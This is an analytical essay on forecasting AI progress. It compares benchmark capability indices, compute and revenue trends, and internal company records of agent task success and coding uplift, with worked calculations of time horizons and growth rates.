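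### Prediction without true units

Defenders of indices can accept most of this and still argue that a forecaster does not need true units. A score that predicts how a model will do on other tests is useful even if one point corresponds to nothing in particular. Ho and colleagues note that many applications of their scale require no intuitive reading of the numbers. Their equation reproduced scores with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 on those with more than 25.

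Anthropic has its own version of the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's note from spring 2026, reports that this version predicts the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons with an R² above 0.99. On this basis, the note predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. The 50% horizon was too long to check with METR's suite.

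An R² that high is weaker evidence of a link between the index and time horizon than it seems. It covers a small number of models from one company, and both quantities rose steadily over the period. Almost any two series that grow over time will correlate strongly. A harder test would be whether models above the trend on the index are also above the trend in time horizon.

Prediction also requires the relationship to hold beyond the models used to fit it. Another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found, this time among very long tasks, would make the conversion inaccurate. The reply therefore works best for short extrapolations that a forecaster can soon check.

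### What a single number hides

The equation gives each test-taker a single capability value, so one with a higher value is predicted to score higher on every benchmark. No such ranking can fit the results of both people and AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

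In August 2026, a group of researchers rebuilt the index with four capabilities for each test-taker instead of one. Each benchmark draws on the four capabilities to different degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also added nine human tiers as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. The new version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-capability index did.

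They named the four axes after the benchmarks that defined them. The axis for older question-answering tests has little to offer a forecaster, because nobody has run those tests on the newest models. On the others, the comparison with people comes out very differently:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Projected next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | – |
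| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Above the average person, below experts | Level with a domain expert by spring 2027 |

A single score would average these into one position relative to people that describes none of the three, and it would be especially misleading for a forecaster whose target depends on the weakest skill. In science, the best model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond, experts score 81%, and skilled generalists score 22%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Such tests reward recall across a whole field, and no person has that breadth, so the models' lead doesn't show that they do research better than scientists.

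Fitting four axes takes more data than fitting one, and only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The fit therefore needed two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, AI was about to pass every tier on the agentic axis but was still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The projected dates should therefore carry little weight, but the difference in profile between people and AI is visible in the raw scores.

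AI models also differ in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a geography test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The software score is more relevant to forecasting a target like Automated Coder, and it ranks Fable 5.1 higher.

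### Two versions of the index

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in its capabilities and safety report (system card) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept Epoch AI's method but fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's.

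Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on the AECI. The trend's slope increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the turning point. The range is wide because very few models came after the turning point. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, and it named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty.

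In the spring, estimates of Mythos Preview's progress differed by index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which an AI carries out many steps by itself, and that mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's.

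Two indices can disagree about how much a model has improved without either being wrong, because they measure different mixtures of skills. Suppose that a new model gains 8 points on coding tests and 1 point on mathematics tests in two months, and that each index is a weighted average of the two. (The real fit is more complicated, but it also gives some benchmarks more influence than others.) An index that is 80% coding then rises by 6.6 points, and one that is 20% coding rises by 2.4. At 14 points a year, those gains equal 5.7 months of progress on the first index and 2.1 months on the second.

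Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was this uneven. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test the ability to exploit known weaknesses in software, into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

However, the mix of benchmarks may not be the main explanation, because the two verdicts were not independent. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview. As a reader pointed out to Todd, the outside estimate of about 161 came from converting Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale. This conversion cannot remove the influence of Anthropic's benchmarks.

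The verdicts were also based on different trend lines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, whereas the trend on Epoch AI's index follows the best model from any company. According to Epoch AI, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, when the industry trend was at 157.1. By early April the trend had reached about 159.5. If Mythos Preview scored 161, Anthropic gained six points in two months, which is about five months of progress at the industry's pace. But the company started two points below the trend and ended less than two points above it, well inside the range Epoch AI expects for a new leading model. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, a possibility Todd also raised.

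In its first AECI chart, Anthropic mistakenly assigned the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. The error inflated the scores of the newest models, but it didn't affect the "six months in two" result, because shifting or stretching a scale evenly leaves the ratio between two slopes unchanged.

Later models have not settled the question. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3 and Claude Opus 5 an AECI of 162.1 in July, and put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 in September. All three are above the old trend line, and Anthropic sees no sign of further acceleration. The 95% intervals are 8 to 11 points wide, equivalent to seven to nine months of progress at 14 points a year. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the industry trend.

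The best index to follow depends on what is being forecast. Todd preferred Anthropic's index for judging whether AI is beginning to speed up AI research, since coding by agents matters more for that than mathematics does, but outsiders cannot inspect most of its benchmarks. Epoch AI's software index covers similar skills with published scores. It also includes models from every major company, so forecasters can use it to tell a general speed-up from one company catching up.

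## Reading compute and revenue trends

Compute and revenue have a true zero and a natural unit (operations and dollars), which benchmark indices lack. However, neither measures ability. Developers use compute before a model exists and earn revenue only after customers find the model useful.

### From computing power to a date

A compute-based forecast starts from an assumed requirement, which is the amount of computation that would train a model able to reach the target with today's algorithms. Developers use more computation every year, and better algorithms get the same result from less. Multiplying these two growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, and the wait follows:

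years = log(requirement / current compute) / log(growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows five-fold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to six-fold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the target needs 10,000 times as much compute and algorithms double in efficiency every year. Effective compute would then grow ten-fold a year, and reaching the target would take four years. Without algorithmic gains, it would take 5.7 years.

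All three inputs are uncertain. Companies publish little about their newest models, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed ones after early 2025. If a company has already completed a run five times as large as Grok 4's, the date in the example comes about eight months earlier. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from comparisons of past models. If the developers with the best algorithms also tend to use the most compute, researchers will attribute gains from algorithms to compute. The requirement is the most uncertain input. At tenfold annual growth, an error of a factor of ten in the requirement shifts the date by only one year, but estimates have differed by much more than a factor of ten.

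### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is Cotra's 2020 estimate of when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it had taken to produce a human brain. Epoch AI summarises her six answers, known as biological anchors.

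The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one brain from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. The other four are used to estimate how long a model with the brain's processing speed would need to train. The genome anchor gives the model as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The three neural network anchors use a parameter count typical of artificial networks, and differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model.

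Cotra converted operations into years by assuming that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, which means it grows about 2.5-fold. The table shows how much later than the lifetime anchor each of the other anchors would be reached at that rate, and at the ten-fold growth in the earlier example.

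| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Cotra's weight | Delay at her rates | Delay at ten-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | – | – |
| Neural network, short | 10^32 | 15% | 10 years | 4 years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 13 years | 5 years |
| Neural network, medium | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 17 years | 6.5 years |
| Neural network, long | 10^37 | 20% | 23 years | 9 years |
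| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 33 years | 13 years |

Cotra capped all three growth factors and expected a faster build-up before 2025, so the delays in her full model differ from these. She assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was too low. Her combined distribution had a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

The data were not enough to determine which anchor was right. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) argues that the method relies far more on theory than a projection of temperatures does, because the analogy between a brain's computation and a model's training is far from obvious. Even the short and long neural network anchors, which use the same estimate of the brain's speed, are 13 years apart at Cotra's rates.

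Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the premises as impressively correct and the conclusion as twenty years too late. Part of the explanation is that Cotra assumed spending would grow slowly, by a factor of 1.4 a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5. With faster growth, every anchor is reached sooner and with less time between them, as the last column shows. The largest known training run used one-twentieth of the raw operations that the lifetime anchor requires, but Cotra stated her requirements for 2020 algorithms. Developers have therefore passed that anchor if algorithms are now more than 20 times as efficient as in 2020.

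Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now mostly give central dates in the 2030s. They think compute trends have predictive value, but note that nobody has independently validated the influential models built on those trends.

### How long compute can keep growing

"Compute" can refer to several series, and Epoch AI's estimates of their growth differ widely:

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
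|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |

The training compute series suits a forecaster whose theory is about what it takes to create a model. A forecaster who wants to know how many AI workers the world could run at once needs a measure of capacity for running models, which can't be calculated directly from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

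Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. It has done so partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which lengthening them further probably isn't worthwhile. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate, for example by using more chips, five-fold annual growth in compute would become 3.6-fold, and the four-year wait in the earlier example would become 4.7 years.

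The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they reach about 80% within five years. After that, four-fold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating economic growth dramatically. Extrapolating the current growth rate of compute is therefore reasonable for two or three years but much more questionable for ten.

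### Why some forecasters prefer revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. The price may differ from the value, but competition from free models is more likely to push it below the value than above it. Some sceptics attribute the sales to hype. Schubert replies that hype is a more plausible explanation for share prices and investment than for spending by people who use AI every day.

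Todd's figures for the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, show revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualised, in early 2026. The total can accelerate like this even if no company does. OpenAI had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic about ten-fold. Suppose firm A grows 3.5-fold and firm B ten-fold, and A starts out nine times as large:

| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of the total |
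|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | – |
| 1 | $31.5 billion | $10 billion | $41.5 billion | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | $110 billion | $100 billion | $210 billion | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | $386 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,386 billion | 6.6-fold |

The total's growth rate is an average of the two firms' growth rates, weighted by their size at the start of the year. As B's share rises, the average moves from A's rate towards B's.

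Later figures show how much of the actual acceleration came from the shift in market share. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic accounted for about $1 billion, $9 billion and $65 billion of this. If each company had kept to Epoch AI's estimate of its longer trend, 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and ten-fold for Anthropic, the total would have grown 4.4-fold in 2025 and 5.4-fold in 2026. It actually grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold, annualised, in 2026. The shift in market share therefore explains roughly a third of the increase in the growth rate. Most of the rest came from Anthropic's own growth, which was seven-fold in seven months.

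Extrapolating revenue uses the same formula as any other exponential trend. Growing from $50 billion, about OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026, to $1 trillion means multiplying revenue by 20. If revenue triples every year, this takes log(20)/log(3), or 2.7 years. If it grows ten-fold every year, it takes 1.3 years.

The meaning of the $1 trillion is less clear. In a comment on Schubert's essay, Josh You of Epoch AI notes that the internet and smartphones each led to about $1 trillion in annual revenue for the leading companies, and neither automated most work. Revenue comparable to the world economy would be a more informative threshold. Josh You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that revenue that tripled every year would reach that level in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it implies that either growth slows within about six years or AI reshapes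 the economy.

### Objections to extrapolating revenue

Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger. An analysis that You quotes in the same discussion found that each doubling of revenue tends to cut a fast-growing software company's percentage growth by a third to a half. The table applies this to a company that starts with $50 billion in revenue and triples it each year (200% growth).

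| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Time from $50 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years |
| One third | 4.7 years |
| One half | 8.3 years |

So far the AI companies have not followed this pattern, since their combined revenue grew faster in both 2025 and 2026. But growth may have slowed within 2026. You and Bye note that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, although the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take literally. As a precedent, they describe how ChatGPT lifted OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after which growth fell to threefold. Coding agents may have caused a similar spurt in 2026.

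Another commenter on Schubert's essay objects that a trend is no evidence about the future unless someone can explain what causes it, since one could extrapolate Tesla's early growth until it took over the world economy. You and Bye suggest that revenue keeps growing because each new level of capability may open a new market that takes years to fill. That makes continued growth plausible, but a long revenue forecast then depends on a forecast of capabilities and can't be an independent check on it. Lifland and colleagues use revenue as one of three ways to set the effective compute that Automated Coder requires.

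The answer also depends on whose revenue one extrapolates. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, and growth in its AI sales has settled at about 70% a year. At that rate a 20-fold increase takes 5.6 years, twice as long as at OpenAI's three-fold pace. Nvidia's customers buy chips in anticipation of future demand and for many purposes, including recommending videos and advertisements. Sales by companies that serve AI to users measure more directly what AI is worth today. However, those companies need chips to serve their customers, so Nvidia's slower growth is a reason to doubt that their faster growth can last.

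Falling prices can hide growth in use. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports that prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July 2026. If prices fall by 25% and revenue stays the same, customers are buying a third more. Supply can also distort revenue. Reuters figures relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025* show that OpenAI's annualised revenue and computing capacity both slightly more than tripled during 2025, from $6 billion to over $20 billion and from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI may have sold all the capacity it had, or it may have bought capacity to match demand. In the first case, the revenue trend partly reflects how fast builders can finish data centres.

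Chip rental prices help separate these cases because they rise when demand outruns supply. Todd reports that the cost of renting computing power historically fell by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Renting an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, then cost around $2 an hour. Todd argues that if AI could fully replace an office worker, the price of running an AI worker would approach a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour. He estimates that one H100 can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price was about 20 cents per worker-hour, or 1/250 of the wage. A sustained rise towards the wage would be strong evidence that AI was replacing people, but a 30% rise is not, because two companies rushing to secure chips could cause it. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

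AI companies also count revenue differently. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected this to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two, so the correction did not reflect a decline in OpenAI's business. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales.

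A consistent difference in accounting has little effect on a forecast. If revenue triples each year, starting from $70 billion instead of $50 billion means it reaches any given level less than four months sooner. Mixing the methods in one series distorts the trend much more. OpenAI's revenue was about $40 billion in August, so a chart that included the $70 billion figure would show a 75% jump by late September and then a 29% fall. By OpenAI's own method, revenue rose 25% and then stayed level.

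"Annualised" revenue is an informal measure. A company can calculate it by scaling up sales from a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year, and for a growing company the result is well above actual sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Mills reports that the company took in just under $4.6 billion during the year.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

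OpenAI's annualised revenue was almost $50 billion in September 2026 and still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected a little over $60 billion. Three-fold annual growth would have produced $60 billion.

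In the same two months, OpenAI published AI proofs of several famous open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use had already risen from 4% in April to 25% in August. Forecasters would have judged AI progress differently depending on whether they looked only at this surge in mathematics or only at OpenAI's flat revenue.

The proofs are strong evidence about what AI can do when a problem is well defined and a computer can check the answer. They are weak evidence about sales, because few customers pay for theorems and a company can publish results from a model it hasn't released yet. The revenue figure is evidence about what customers will pay one company for its current products. Revenue can stay flat while AI improves if customers switch to a competitor, prices fall, or customers haven't yet worked out how to use the new abilities.

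Customers switching to competitors probably contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *OpenAI被困在增长里*, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 won 5.9% of spending on access for software developers, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. It also puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. But GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, so its poor reception can hardly explain October's flat revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that customers had not increased their spending. That fits switching, lower prices and weak demand equally well.

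The industry's total revenue is more informative than one company's, which can stay flat whether or not the industry is slowing. Suppose OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion for two months while Anthropic's grew from $65 billion. If Anthropic had kept its old pace of ten-fold growth a year, it would have reached $95 billion, and the total would have risen by 26%, which is still four-fold growth a year. If Anthropic had slowed to three-fold growth a year, the total would have been growing at less than two-fold a year, a sharp break from the trend.

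Two months is also short compared with the lag between capability and adoption, which has varied widely. GPT-3 remained a niche product for more than two years, until ChatGPT gave the public an easy way to use its successors. Coding agents spread much faster. You and Bye suggest that they reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the following quarter. With a lag of three months to two years, revenue in November 2026 mostly reflects abilities that models had by the summer or earlier. You and Bye also expect revenue to keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving now, so strong sales in 2027 would not by themselves show that progress had continued.

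## Checking benchmark trends against records of real work

Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not which tasks it completes for them. OpenAI now publishes a record of the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents, sorted by how long each would take a person. METR's time horizons use nearly the same unit, so a forecaster can check one against the other.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

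OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company first measured coding agents' success on real work. Researchers give the agents tasks during their normal work, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a human and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

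On 18 November, OpenAI followed this with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same main title, which used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
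| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differed more by kind of work than between these two bands. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

Completing a task without any intervention is a strict standard. The September report also counted tasks as successful when a person intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of tasks alone, they completed more than 70% in total, including tasks where a person helped.

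In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the success rates, because an agent can complete some three-day tasks and still fail at most four-hour ones. But a forecaster who read the announcement as a time horizon of several days would be far too optimistic about this kind of work.

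Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of the company's AI research while humans remain involved, and that this research as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam converted a model's ECI score into a METR-style time horizon, then divided it by a horizon estimated from the company's internal data. At 80% success, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The time horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, are 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

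Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with the leading edge of the ECI on 1 September, which converts to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

We can roughly reproduce OpenAI's 12 minutes by fitting METR's curve to the two bands in the table. The geometric middle of each band is 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. In October the odds of success were 46/54, or 0.85, in the first band and 35/65, or 0.54, in the second. The odds therefore fell by a factor of 1.58 when the tasks became twice as long, which makes β, the steepness of METR's curve, log2(1.58), or 0.66. The formulas for the 50% and 80% horizons then give these results:

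| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks imply. The reconstruction also shows slow growth at 80% success, but the internal 50% horizon doubled every five months, at the slow end of the three to five months estimated from METR's data for recent models. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and on a flatter curve the 80% horizon is further below the 50% horizon.

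The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of the two. Neither band has a success rate near 80%, so the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. If October's rate for the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours either way. Reliable data on short tasks would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon than a curve fitted to long ones.

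The gap in level is still large at 50% success. METR's November update gave recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about one work week, or 40 hours, which is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. This comparison doesn't depend on the ECI or an 80% horizon. The evidence that benchmarks overstate the level of ability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they overstate its growth.

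### What could explain the gap

Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

Converting an ECI score to hours adds error because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to much shorter horizons. The general index also includes skills that matter little for this work. GPT-6 Astra scores two points lower on Epoch AI's software index than on the general one. If the two scales are comparable, and five points represent one doubling, using the software score would shorten the converted horizon by about a quarter. That is a minor correction to a 33-fold gap, and the 18-fold gap doesn't depend on the ECI.

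The objection about Anthropic applies mainly to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work at OpenAI and Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's data with its own model, so a lead at Anthropic can't explain them. Such a lead could still mean that the two companies' records understate what the best AI can do at work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all work, not a success rate, so it can't be converted into a time horizon and compared with OpenAI's.

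METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by AI. However, METR's estimate comes from benchmarks, so it can't show that benchmark gains carry over to real work, which is what Naam disputes. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

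Impossible tasks could matter a lot, especially at 80% success. Real requests can depend on a missing file or a mistaken idea, which makes them impossible for any worker to complete. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%. If that were true of each of OpenAI's bands in October, the agents' success rates on the possible tasks would be 57.5% and 44%, instead of 46% and 35% on all tasks. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 to 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but even if 20% of tasks were impossible, the benchmark's 50% horizon would still be about ten times as long as the internal one.

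How each organisation counts human time may explain more. METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take, whereas OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their own code. In its original paper, METR compared the two groups on a few changes to its own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher and the same ratio applies, the internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is equivalent to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, and the gap disappears at the upper end. This is only a possibility, because the range comes from very few tasks and nobody has published whose working time OpenAI's estimates represent. Still, the 18-fold difference in hours could overstate the difference in what the agents can do.

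### When people delegate harder tasks

People tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hide the improvement. In a hypothetical example, researchers delegate 100 tasks in March and 100 in October, each of which would take a person two to four hours.

| Kind of task | Delegated in March | Completed in March | Delegated in October | Completed in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
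| Routine | 60 | 42 (70%) | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Difficult | 40 | 8 (20%) | 75 | 30 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The agents became better at both kinds of task, and their success rate on the difficult ones doubled. The overall rate stayed at 50% because researchers delegated a larger share of difficult tasks. We can remove this effect by keeping the mix fixed. If researchers had delegated March's mix again in October, the agents would have completed 48 of the 60 routine tasks and 16 of the 40 difficult ones, raising the overall rate from 50% to 64%.

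There is good evidence that people have been delegating more ambitious work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI likewise reported in September that its researchers had delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time.

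Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty. With success rates of 79% for watching training runs and 25% for serving code, moving a tenth of all tasks from the first kind to the second would lower the overall rate by 5.4 percentage points, even if the agents stayed the same.

The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the model, because researchers may learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

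These records also cover only work that people chose to delegate. OpenAI's researchers used agents very little for high-level planning, so the agents' success rates provide almost no evidence about research judgement, the area where Kinniment and colleagues found models weakest.

### How much faster AI makes people

Records of delegated tasks leave out work that people and AI do together, which coding uplift includes. Estimates of uplift vary widely. METR's experiment with open-source developers, reported in early 2026, found uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 for two groups. In a survey of Anthropic staff that spring, the answers had a geometric mean of 4, an average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.

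METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task, then compared the times. Uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so taking 18% less time is an uplift of 1/0.82, or about 1.2. Randomisation is the best way to avoid confusing the effect of AI with differences between tasks, but it works only on tasks developers agree to submit. By the time of this experiment, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thinks its estimates are too low.

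This selection can substantially lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI speeds up 40 of them by a factor of 4 and the other 60 by a factor of 1.1. With AI, the whole set takes 64.5 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.55. If the developer withholds the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the measured uplift is 1.1.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions, which can be badly wrong. In METR's first experiment, in 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. Their perceived uplift was 1.25 and their real uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 2.7 instead of 4. Nobody knows whether different people with much better tools make the same error.

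METR also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, and recommended larger samples and finer answer options.

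The two methods also measure different quantities. METR's experiment measured the time saved on tasks that developers already planned to do. A person answering a survey may include extra work that would not have been worth doing by hand, such as a chart for every minor experiment. Someone who produces four times as much work may therefore not produce four times as much value. Engineers also do more than write code. If coding takes half their time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job takes 62.5% as long, an uplift of 1.6. The developers and the AI models were different too, so part of the difference between the estimates may be real.

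OpenAI has tried a third approach, asking staff what they would give up to keep their agents. The Rundown AI reports that 101 people responded, and the median respondent would have given up either 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power for three months of access. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the uplift is 10/6, or about 1.67.

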